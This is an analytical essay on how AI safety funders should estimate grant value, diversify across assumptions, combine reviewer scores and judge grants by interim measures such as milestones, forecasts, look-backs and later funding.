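Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, its estimates for the projects it picks will be too high on average, because a project is more likely to be picked if the funder has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a funder who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With fifty equally good proposals, the expected disappointment is 2.25 standard deviations.

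The curse weakens when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that if the three true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had put the disappointments at only 0.22 and 0.05, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

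The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder knew about such projects beforehand. Suppose the true values of proposals, θ, follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and an estimate x equals θ plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ given x is proportional to

exp[−(θ − μ)²/(2τ²)] × exp[−(x − θ)²/(2σ²)].

A product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. Taking the logarithm and setting the derivative to zero gives (x − θ)/σ² = (θ − μ)/τ², and therefore

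corrected estimate = μ + w(x − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w is close to 1 when errors are small compared with the real differences between projects, and close to 0 when they are large. Suppose a funder's proposals are worth 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The funder estimates a familiar kind of project at 30 units with an error of 5, and a speculative one at 60 with an error of 30. The weights are 0.8 and 0.1, so the corrected estimates are 26 and 15, which puts the familiar project ahead. If the prior is right, a funder that picks the highest corrected estimate will on average get what it expects.

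Correcting the estimates by shrinking them towards the mean can change their ranking only if some are more uncertain than others. If all are equally uncertain, they shrink by the same proportion and stay in the same order, though the board still gets a more realistic forecast. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as knowing the winner's value or avoiding regret over the choice.

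A funder never observes τ or σ directly, but it can learn something about their ratio. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for technology companies that splits each product test in two and uses one half to predict the other. A funder could similarly have two people estimate every proposal without consulting each other. If their errors are independent and equally large, regressing one set of estimates on the other gives a slope that estimates w. If both people rely on the same mistaken assumption, the slope will be too high.

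### Heavy tails in the values and in the errors

The formula above holds for normal distributions, but the true values in a hits-based portfolio have a heavy tail, so a single weight w is wrong for almost every project.

Suppose 1% of proposals are worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing, and estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. A proposal with an estimate of 40 is almost certainly worthless, because worthless proposals overestimated by 40 are far more common than valuable ones underestimated by 60. A proposal with an estimate of 60 has a 99.6% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is almost 100. A funder who assumed that the proposals' values were normally distributed, with the same mean and variance, would value the two proposals at about 20 and 30.

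Azevedo and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in tests of Microsoft's Bing search engine, where a few changes account for a large share of the improvement. Under a heavy-tailed prior fitted to such data, analysts should shrink ordinary estimates a great deal and extreme ones very little. A change that costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain in quality is worth making if its estimated effect is at least 2.39 standard errors above zero. At five times that cost, the threshold rises to only 3.61. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports simulations in which true effects had heavy tails but the analyst assumed a normal prior. In the most extreme cases, the corrected estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones.

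This favours trusting the most impressive proposals, but that depends on large errors being very rare. Suppose one in twenty worthless proposals looks exactly like a hit because the funder has misjudged it. A proposal that looks like a hit then has only a 17% chance of being one, and its expected value falls from almost 100 units to 17.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyzes the general case, in which a project's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error. If both have thin tails, a very high score usually comes from some of each, so stricter selection still finds better projects. But if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and as selection gets stricter, the selected projects eventually become no better than projects picked at random.

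*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested a related prediction in simulations that picked the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates, whose true values had a fixed ceiling. As the number of candidates grew, the winner's true value kept rising if the scoring errors were normally distributed, but rose and then fell if they were heavy-tailed. The exception was when the tail was so close to normal that the decline would have come only beyond 512 candidates. A funder whose scoring errors are heavy-tailed can therefore end up with a worse winner by inviting more applications.

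For safety grants, both the true values and the errors in estimating them probably have heavy tails. The worked example multiplied uncertain inputs, so their errors multiply too, and the largest error came from the input that mattered most. In such cases the funder can apply the correction to the logarithms of the estimates instead. If true values and errors are equally spread out on that scale, an estimate 100 times the typical value suggests a true value about 10 times the typical one. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent of the true values, because ambitious projects tend to vary more in value and to be harder to assess. An easy precaution is to have someone who hasn't seen the original calculation redo it for the few highest-ranked proposals, where large mistakes are most likely.

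### How many paths to try

When a funder can't tell which approach to a problem will work, it can fund several at once. The economist Richard Nelson analysed this strategy in 1961 for military research and development. He argued that it can be worthwhile to start several designs and choose among them once more is known, because early estimates of a design's cost and performance are unreliable and the early stages of development are cheap compared with the later ones.

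The gain from starting several designs comes from the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse. If designs really differ in quality and early work reveals which is best, starting three designs instead of one improves the expected result by 0.85 standard deviations. Starting five improves it by 1.16 and ten by 1.54, so each extra design adds less than the one before.

If a problem needs only one solution, a portfolio's value depends on the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n independent projects that each succeed with probability p. At p = 10%, five projects have a 41% chance, ten have 65% and twenty have 88%. The nth project helps only if all the others fail, so it adds p(1 − p)^(n − 1) to that chance. If a solution is worth 100 units and each project costs 2, it is worth funding up to sixteen projects. If every success instead does a separate 100 units of good, each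 project has an expected value of 10 units however many others there are.

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) finds that a company should run a few large tests when most of the gains come from typical ideas, but try more ideas in smaller tests when the gains come from rare big successes. Smaller tests suffice in the second case because a very large improvement is visible even in a small sample. That reasoning applies to safety research only if successful projects look different from unsuccessful ones early on.

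### Projects that share an assumption

If ten projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% only if they are independent. In the table below, each project relies on an assumption about future AI that has a 50% chance of being true. If an assumption is true, each project that relies on it has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. The expected number of successes is one in every row.

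| What the ten projects assume | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All share one assumption | 45% |
| Two unrelated assumptions, five projects each | 56% |
| Five unrelated assumptions, two projects each | 63% |
| Ten unrelated assumptions | 65% |
| Two rival assumptions, exactly one of them true | 67% |

If all the projects share one assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds can never exceed 50%, however many the funder adds. Splitting the projects between two rival assumptions works slightly better than choosing completely independent projects, because whenever one group is bound to fail, the other still has a chance.

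Investors have the same problem when their companies depend on the same market. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that banks use for loan defaults to calculate the probability of each possible number of big successes when market conditions and sector effects link the investments. *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem* (Savona, Alberini and colleagues, 2023) argues that large funds can pool long-shot treatments for cancer or rare genetic diseases and offer investors an acceptable risk. This looks difficult for Alzheimer's disease, because there are few viable projects, each is very likely to fail, and investors can't diversify enough.

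In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that safety funders should support work across the range of reasonable assumptions. Her main example was how closely future general AI would resemble the systems of the time. If the resemblance was close, researchers could learn from experiments on existing systems; otherwise, they needed theory. Other assumptions concerned whether to specify goals directly or have a system learn them from data, and whether an advanced system would be one unified agent or many separately trained parts. She thought some combinations were neglected, such as modular systems and less popular learning algorithms. By this standard, the controversial theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was useful because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

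Parts of the list are out of date. Large language models now dominate the field, and researchers can test many safety methods on them directly, so the case for studying, for example, agents trained by evolution strategies is weaker than it was. But much of the field now assumes that the systems that eventually pose the greatest danger will be similar enough to today's models for the results to carry over. Many projects also rely on narrower assumptions, such as that a model's written reasoning will keep revealing what it plans to do, or that developers will have time to fix the problems that tests uncover. A funder could therefore support fifty projects at thirty organizations whose success depends on only three or four assumptions.

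Covering an assumption is worth more when the assumption is more likely. Suppose exactly one of two rival assumptions is true, with chances of 80% and 20%, and each project has a 20% chance of success if its assumption holds. The first project on the more likely assumption adds 16 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, while the first on the other adds 4. Each further project on the same assumption adds less, so the funder should put seven projects on the more likely assumption before putting any on the other. With ten projects, the best split is eight and two. Krakovna's principle still supports funding some unfashionable work, but how much depends on probabilities that researchers dispute.

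Correlation between projects has one advantage if they run one after another. When ten projects share an assumption and the first shows that it is false, the funder can save the cost of the other nine. This is a reason to test a shared assumption cheaply before funding everything that depends on it.

### Scores, champions, lotteries and runners-up

A funder with several reviewers also needs a rule for turning their opinions into grants, and the usual one is to average their scores. Critics say that averaging favours proposals nobody objects to, and that the best long shots are ones that a single reviewer loves and the others dislike.

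Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reviews the evidence on average scores and finds it discouraging. Lauer and colleagues (2015) studied whether review rankings identified which of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute would produce a highly cited paper. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the rankings scored 0.52. Graves and colleagues (2011) estimated that 59% of 620 funded Australian grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. Most such studies can follow only funded proposals, so they can't show whether the scores correctly rejected the rest. The American stimulus programme after the 2008 financial crisis partly overcame this problem by letting the Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that had missed the cut-off. Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference in citation impact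 per dollar between these and 458 grants above the cut-off.

The main alternative is a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The study of Villum's programme relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk, so it can't show whether the votes led Villum to fund better projects. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, programme directors choose projects without a panel. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the directors favour proposals on which reviewers disagree, with no significant loss in short-term performance. Coefficient's system is closer to ARPA-E's than to a panel, because an investigator usually needs approval from just one other person.

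Lotteries make the least use of reviewers' judgement. New Zealand's Health Research Council holds a lottery among proposals that pass peer review, and Krakovna suggested the same design for AI safety. It saves reviewers from drawing fine distinctions that their scores can't support. Surveyed scientists generally accept a lottery after peer review but reject a completely random one.

In September 2026 Wang compared these approaches on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The conference publishes every reviewer's score for both rejected and accepted papers. For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers by several rules and selected from the top of each ranking a number equal to 10% of that year's accepted papers. He then compared the selected papers' citations over two years with those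 expected from a lottery, measuring each paper by its citation percentile among that year's submissions.

| Rule | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score (the runners-up) | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement between reviewers | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer, adjusting for the average score | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

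The runners-up beat the papers with one enthusiastic supporter by 7.75 points (4.35 to 11.09). When Wang selected only 1% as many papers as the conference had accepted, the runners-up's gain over a lottery rose to 10.7 points. He also paired papers that had the same average score, year and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance threshold and the other did not. In the 698 pairs with known citations, having such a reviewer made a difference of only 0.17 points (interval −2.60 to 2.76).

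The study tests scores rather than real golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket may save it for a proposal they know something about that no score records. Wang could also find later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. For a hits-based funder, the most serious limitation is the outcome measure, which Wang says can't establish how a rule performs in the extreme tail. If champions doubled the share of papers in the top 1%, from 1% to 2%, and the extra ones replaced papers of middling rank, the average percentile would rise by only half a point, too little for this study to detect.

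So the evidence supports using average scores by default, and any other rule has to pick grants that do better than the runners-up. It doesn't rule out a few champion's votes, and a funder that tries them should record which grants they produced and which runners-up they displaced.

### A few strong bets or many small ones

One mathematical argument for concentration comes from *All Eggs in One Basket*, in which Celik-Katreniak, Khazanov and colleagues show that spreading a fixed budget can increase risk if more money makes a project more likely to succeed. Suppose each $1 million adds 10 percentage points to a project's chance of success. A funder that spends $6 million on one project has a 60% chance of success. If it splits the money equally between two independent projects, each has a 30% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. They suggest this is why risk-averse venture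 capitalists limit how widely they diversify.

For long shots, the effect almost disappears. If a budget can give one project a 10% chance of success or ten projects a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one success is 10% in the first case and 9.6% in the second. Practical reasons for concentration matter more. Grantmakers have limited time, and spending more of it on each proposal reduces their errors and weakens the optimizer's curse. Some work also needs a large team or expensive computing before it can produce anything.

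One argument for spreading money across projects is that funders' estimates are poor, and they may misjudge an assumption that several projects share. Another is that a project's tenth million usually achieves less than its first. Spreading the money also brings in more teams, some of which the funder may have underrated.

Suppose a funder can make ten standard grants and has fifty proposals, whose true values average 10 units with a standard deviation of 10. If the funder should give its estimates a weight of 0.8, the top proposal is worth about 30 units on average and the top ten about 22 each. If the weight should be 0.1, those averages fall to 17 and 14. Giving the whole budget to the top proposal is better only if ten times the money achieves more than 7.4 times as much at a weight of 0.8, or 8.4 times as much at a weight of 0.1, and few research teams could use the extra money that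 well.

The answer changes if one proposal is far ahead of the rest. If the funder has good reason to think that the top proposal is worth 80 units and the next nine only 2 each, funding that proposal alone is better once ten times the money achieves a little over 1.2 times as much. That reason would have to be independent of the estimate that ranked the proposal first.

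## What to measure before a large success arrives

A funder may wait many years for a hit, and until then it has to judge its projects by interim measures. An interim measure is anything observable before a hit, such as a publication, a milestone or a scored forecast, that serves as evidence of later value. It is informative only if projects that will produce a hit are more likely to show it than other projects.

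### How far a milestone should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of a hit afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

When a project reaches a milestone, the likelihood ratio is the chance that an eventual hit reaches it divided by the chance that a non-hit does. When a project misses the milestone, the ratio uses their chances of missing it instead. The table applies the rule to three milestones, with invented figures and a hit rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

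| Milestone within three years | Eventual hits that reach it | Other projects that reach it | Chance of a hit if reached | Chance of a hit if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team publishes a paper | 95% | 80% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| Another team reproduces the result | 90% | 30% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| An AI developer tries the method | 50% | 2% | 20% | 0.5% |

Most projects publish something, so a publication raises the chance of a hit only slightly, but the lack of one cuts that chance to a quarter of what it was. Common milestones are therefore mainly useful for spotting projects in trouble. Possible hits are easier to spot from rare milestones, such as a developer trying a project's method, though a project that reaches this one still has an 80% chance of not being a hit.

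A funder with hardly any hits can't measure what share of hits reached a milestone, but it can still calculate an upper limit on a project's chance of a hit after reaching it. That limit is the overall hit rate divided by the share of all projects that reach the milestone. If 1% of projects become hits and half of all projects reach the milestone, a project that reaches it has at most a 2% chance of becoming a hit.

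Milestones count as separate evidence only if they are independent, given whether the project is a hit. Three independent milestones with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise the chance of a hit from 1% to 21%. A paper, a talk and a blog post about the same experiment are closer to one milestone, which would raise the chance only to 2.9%.

How much the board learns from a milestone also depends on when it checks. Suppose that by year three, developers have tried the methods from just 20% of eventual hits and 10% of other projects. Missing this milestone lowers a project's chance of being a hit only from 1% to 0.89%, so the board learns almost nothing from it.

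### Why early citations undervalue unusual work

Citations from the first two or three years are a common interim measure of research, but they can mislead funders, particularly about unusual papers. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for 14 years. (NBER's 2016 summary of the working paper gives 773,311.) They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and they gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. Only 11% of papers were novel by this measure, and those scoring in the top 1% of their field counted as highly novel.

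Over the full 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers with no new combinations of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year. Their citation counts also varied 15% more. But in the first three years they were less likely to be among the most cited, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers had a clear advantage only with at least nine years of citations. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower Impact Factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

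A funder that ranked its grantees by three years of citations would therefore tend to mark down the papers with the best long-run prospects. It shouldn't simply reward novelty instead, because if novelty raises the odds by 40%, a 1% chance becomes about 1.4%, and many pairs of ordinary proposals differ by more than that. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, also describe a study by Uzzi and others in which the most cited papers combined mostly conventional references with a few unusual ones. Franzoni and Veugelers report that newer measures based on the words in a paper predict Nobel Prize-winning papers better than measures based on citations.

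The exact delays may not apply to AI safety. The papers in the study came from every field and are 25 years old, and machine learning researchers probably cite new work faster than most. A highly cited paper is also only a rough stand-in for a hit.

### Scoring a funder's forecasts

A funder can also write down what it expects from each grant and later check whether it happened. Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could attach forecasts to their internal case for a grant. One forecast was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date, and another was an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed the 2,850 forecasts that staff had made by March 2022. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false.

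He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast p and its outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)².

Brier scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy did slightly better, at 0.217. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 on a different set of questions.

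The score combines two abilities. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means separating events that will happen from events that won't. If b is the share of all forecast events that happened, and forecasts with the same probability form a group, then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b).

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability given to a group of events and the share of those events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and b, the share of all events that happened.

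Open Philanthropy's forecasters were reasonably well calibrated, except when they gave an event more than a 90% chance. Those events happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were only eight such forecasts. Events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time. Errors in low forecasts matter more to a funder of long shots, but they are harder to confirm because a handful of events can double the observed rate.

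Resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, equivalent to sorting the events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happen and one in which 31% do. About half of the events happened, so someone who forecast 50% every time would have been well calibrated and scored 0.25. The improvement on 0.25 therefore had to come from resolution, although Prieto attributes the overall score mostly to good calibration. Staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast, and Prieto was unsure whether more effort would be worthwhile.

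These figures have other weaknesses. Staff usually scored their own forecasts. They hadn't yet scored 487 forecasts that were due, often because they were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. About half of the forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

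*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) is a similar review by GiveWell, which mostly funds global health. It covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 from 2021 to 2023. Events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. Among forecasts between 10% and 20%, for example, the average was 17%, and a quarter of the events happened.

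GiveWell considered it a more important problem that some of its forecasts depended on analyses nobody had done by the deadline. It had given a 60% chance that a water-treatment programme would look at least as cost-effective as a benchmark by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update its estimate. It also found that its staff and the organizations it works with were often too optimistic about timelines. Safety funders should watch for the same bias, because a two-year delay can make a useful project finish too late to matter.

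The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* (2024) recommends asking outside reviewers of research proposals for such forecasts too. Programme managers could then compare each reviewer's forecasts with what the funded projects achieved, which would give reviewers an incentive to improve. Coefficient Giving still uses forecasts internally, so it should by now have several more years of forecasts to score.

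### Why forecasting milestones is not forecasting hits

The Brier score is almost useless for testing forecasts of rare hits. Suppose the hit rate is 1%, and three people give every project a 0%, 1% and 2% chance of being a hit. Their expected scores are 0.0100, 0.0099 and 0.0100, and until the first hit arrives, the person who says 0% has a perfect score. Yet if a hit is worth 1,000 units, they value each project at 0, 10 and 20 units, so they would disagree about whether to fund a project that costs 5 or 15.

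Choosing well also improves the score only a little. In the earlier example of 100 projects with unequal prospects, someone who could identify the ten good ones got eight times as much expected value for the same money. But their expected Brier score would be 0.0094, compared with 0.0099 for someone who gave every project a 1% chance.

Forecasting milestones accurately doesn't show that a funder can predict which projects will have large payoffs. A grantmaker needs to know a team to forecast whether it will hire three people by June. But to forecast whether the team's method will matter to AI developers in ten years, the grantmaker has to know how AI will develop, what other researchers will discover, and what developers will be willing to pay for.

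A better test uses events that are uncommon but much more frequent than hits. For example, a funder could forecast the chance that a leading developer will use each grant's results within four years. If it made 200 independent forecasts of 5%, it should expect about ten to come true. Accurate forecasts would lead to three or fewer only about 1% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the funder was too optimistic. But few funders have 200 such grants, and the test takes four years.

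### Looking back at finished grants

A look-back is a review of a finished grant that compares what happened with what the funder expected. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes reviews done two to three years after a grant, for accountability and learning. Within two weeks of publication, GiveWell found an error in one of its impact estimates, rechecked both reviews and corrected them. GiveWell staff admitted in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar on four look-backs, that they had not always done such reviews as well as they should have.

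GiveWell can compare a programme's actual cost per person reached with the cost it expected, but reviewers of AI safety grants have no comparable unit. Sempere faced this problem in 2021 when he reviewed grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which were small and often speculative, many of them for AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he rated 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund had made them.

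| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants, or 48%, at least met expectations. That rate would stay at 48% if the six grants with little information all failed, and rise to 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere excluded five more grants because of a perceived conflict of interest.

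One grant evaluator relied mostly on brief searches of Google and two online forums. At first he took a lack of search results as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most individual ratings private, partly because a mistaken public rating could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

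One rating Sempere did publish shows how far such a review is from measuring safety. A $39,000 grant paid Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depended mostly on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which he couldn't measure.

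Sempere described the results as a 30% to 40% success rate and suggested that the fund might have been taking the right amount of risk. The ratings can't show whether it was, because they compare each project with the expectations for it, so a modest project that does what was promised counts as much as a breakthrough. If each grant had a 1% chance of being a hit, 23 grants would include at least one hit only about 21% of the time, whatever share of them met their ordinary goals. His observation that people with experience of similar work did better is more useful to a funder, although it comes from few grants and his own ratings.

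The fund made many more grants than Sempere reviewed. EA Funds, which ran it, counts over 820 since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Critics have continued to ask for a fuller evaluation. One complained that they could find no trace of a video game about an AI safety problem almost two years after the fund granted $100,000 for it in 2022. The person who evaluated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect. Another manager said the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results.

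Even a finished game would have been hard to judge. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One participant in the discussion knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it, while another knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through it. A survey asking researchers what first interested them in the field would have been better evidence than the number of players or these anecdotes.

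The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that its track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, so a new team should build its own record under another name. A donor who judges a fund by its record after the staff have changed may therefore be relying on the wrong people's results. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, including assessments of impact. The first is due before the end of the year.

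### Later funding as a measure of value

Other reviewers look at how much money a grantee raises later. In 2023 four of Manifund's regrantors, who each receive a budget to give away as they see fit, granted $143,000 to the founders of Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the organization that received Coefficient's $160 million grant.

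Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this as a return on investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, for a 53-fold return. On this basis, the original $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant, the stake bought with the $143,000 is worth less than the whole regranting budget. Manifund also leaves out dilution, the reduction in early investors' share of a company each time it sells new shares. If each year's donors had bought a fifth of Timaeus, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the 2023 donors' share almost in half. Their stake would then be worth $3.9 million,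 about 27 times what they gave.

A more basic objection is that the $160 million is a cost. It shows what Coefficient is willing to spend on Resolution's future work, but nobody yet knows how much safer that work will make AI. If the work achieves nothing, a larger grant will just mean that more money was wasted. The grant is still somewhat useful as an interim measure, because Coefficient presumably investigated the team before committing so much money.

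But Coefficient's decision may not be independent of Manifund's. *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier staff review by Richardson, quotes Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, as fairly sure that Manifund's public support had helped the group win later funding. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway, but several months later. If so, the counterfactual value of the first grant is mostly the value of those months, plus some chance that the group would never have started without it.

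Manifund makes similar claims in a fundraising post for its 2026 programme. Its regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, after other funders had given Apollo about $2 million. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026 and infers a roughly tenfold return. But the sum a company raises is different from its valuation, which is the price investors put on the whole company. Even Apollo's valuation would mostly reflect the profits investors expected.

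A high valuation is evidence of safety value only if companies that reduce risk are more likely to get one than companies that don't. Suppose one company sells developers a test that finds dangerous behaviour, and another sells them a test that mainly helps them reassure their customers. Investors might value the second company more highly, because developers would rather buy a test they will pass. A valuation does show that a company can hire people and survive, which most routes to a large success require. It would be stronger evidence of safety value if the buyers were the ones harmed when the test missed dangerous behaviour, and could find out that it had.

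The same post argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove a programme's value. That would be true if someone had independently measured those successes and found them worth more than the whole programme cost. But Manifund chose the successes afterwards, with help from an AI model that ranked its past grants. Most of its evidence is later funding, growth in staff or audience, and use of the work by others.

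### What happens when money depends on the measure

Interim measures become less informative once grantees know their funding depends on them. In the table above, developers try the methods of 50% of eventual hits and 2% of other projects, so a trial raises the chance of a hit from 1% to 20%. Suppose the funder then renews only projects that have had a trial. Grantees ask friends at AI companies to run their code once, and the figures rise to 60% and 20%. A trial now raises the chance of a hit to only 2.9%, although the board sees far more trials.

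Counting trials can distort research even when everyone is honest. A team that needs a trial by December will naturally choose a method that is easy to try, even if it expects another to matter more. The count then no longer means what it did before, and the shift toward methods that are easy to try can lower the hit rate.

Franzoni and Veugelers report evidence of such changes among applicants to the European Research Council, a public funder that aims to support risky research. Early-career researchers who won grants afterwards produced more highly novel work than those who did not. But part of the difference arose because rejected applicants cut back on novel work. The researchers who studied them interpret this as preparation for applying again with safer topics. (Risky projects can also have trouble getting renewed.)

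Funders can start optimizing for a measure in the same way. A commenter on Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) suggested that when a large funder supports a project, part of the money should repay the small funder who backed it first. This would reduce the temptation to wait for someone else to pay. But, as the commenter recognized, it would also encourage small funders to back whatever they expected Coefficient, a large funder, to fund anyway. They would become better at predicting its taste, and might neglect projects whose value only they could see.

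A funder can limit the damage by using some measures only for learning, and by having someone with no stake in the renewal check them. Open Philanthropy's system made this difficult because investigators typically scored their old forecasts while investigating whether to renew the grant.

### Can grantmakers learn from outcomes?

In 2025 the head of an AI policy advocacy group argued that AI safety grantmakers are unlikely to learn to do their jobs well. Several major funders had recently rejected the group, which then suspended operations, so the critic had a personal stake in the argument. The critic looked at the professional backgrounds of these grantmakers at five large funders and found that none had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

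One critic argued that funders in most fields can learn by trial and error, since a malaria funder can see whether malaria declines. But the main outcome in AI governance is whether a catastrophe happens, and by the time anyone knows, it may be too late to change the grants. Funders would therefore need good interim measures, and the critic saw no sign that they had agreed on any. Without such measures, the critic argued, grantmakers fund what appeals to them, which tends to be research because many are former researchers.

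The proposed remedy was a written rubric that gives points for specific achievements. Grantmakers could overrule the total if they explained why. The critic had used such rubrics to evaluate services for homeless people. For example, a programme might earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

One Long-Term Future Fund manager replied that no functioning fund had formal grantmaking criteria, and the critic gave examples of funds that do. A second grantmaker had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms" (one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe), but had since concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right. A third worried that advocates scored on meetings with Congress would schedule hundreds of pointless ones. The critic replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that a restaurant that washes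 its dishes to pass a hygiene inspection isn't cheating, because clean dishes are what the inspector wants.

Rubrics work best when they score something close to the goal, as they do for restaurants. Providing apartments is most of what a housing programme is for, but a paper or a meeting is several uncertain steps away from a safer AI system. Traditional foundations that fund basic science have the same difficulty, so experience at one would not remove it. The evidence on review scores gives little reason to expect that a more detailed form would help reviewers identify the best long shots.

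Unwritten judgements are hard to learn from. If a funder records why it prefers one project to another, it can later check which of its reasons predicted success. It should also record and check its reasons for rejecting applications.

Open Philanthropy originally expected to review each grant in depth but chose lighter check-ins instead, usually an informal call about every six months. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that staff had learned little from tracking individual grants closely, because most were long shots that could fail without any mistake by the funder or the grantee.

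Davis distinguished between updates, lessons and impact. An update is news that raises or lowers the expected value of a grant. A lesson changes how the funder gives money, and impact is a major change in the world. If a grant with a 50% chance of success fails, the failure is an update but not necessarily a lesson.

One of Davis's examples shows how a funder can draw a lesson too soon. A programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States placed 58 people in 2016, against a goal of 150. Open Philanthropy concluded that demand was weaker and the visa process harder than it had thought, and largely for that reason did not renew the grant. Two of the participating farms later obtained another 59 visas for Haitian farmers without Open Philanthropy's support. Davis acknowledged that the funder might have stopped too early, or that the farms might no longer have needed its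 help.

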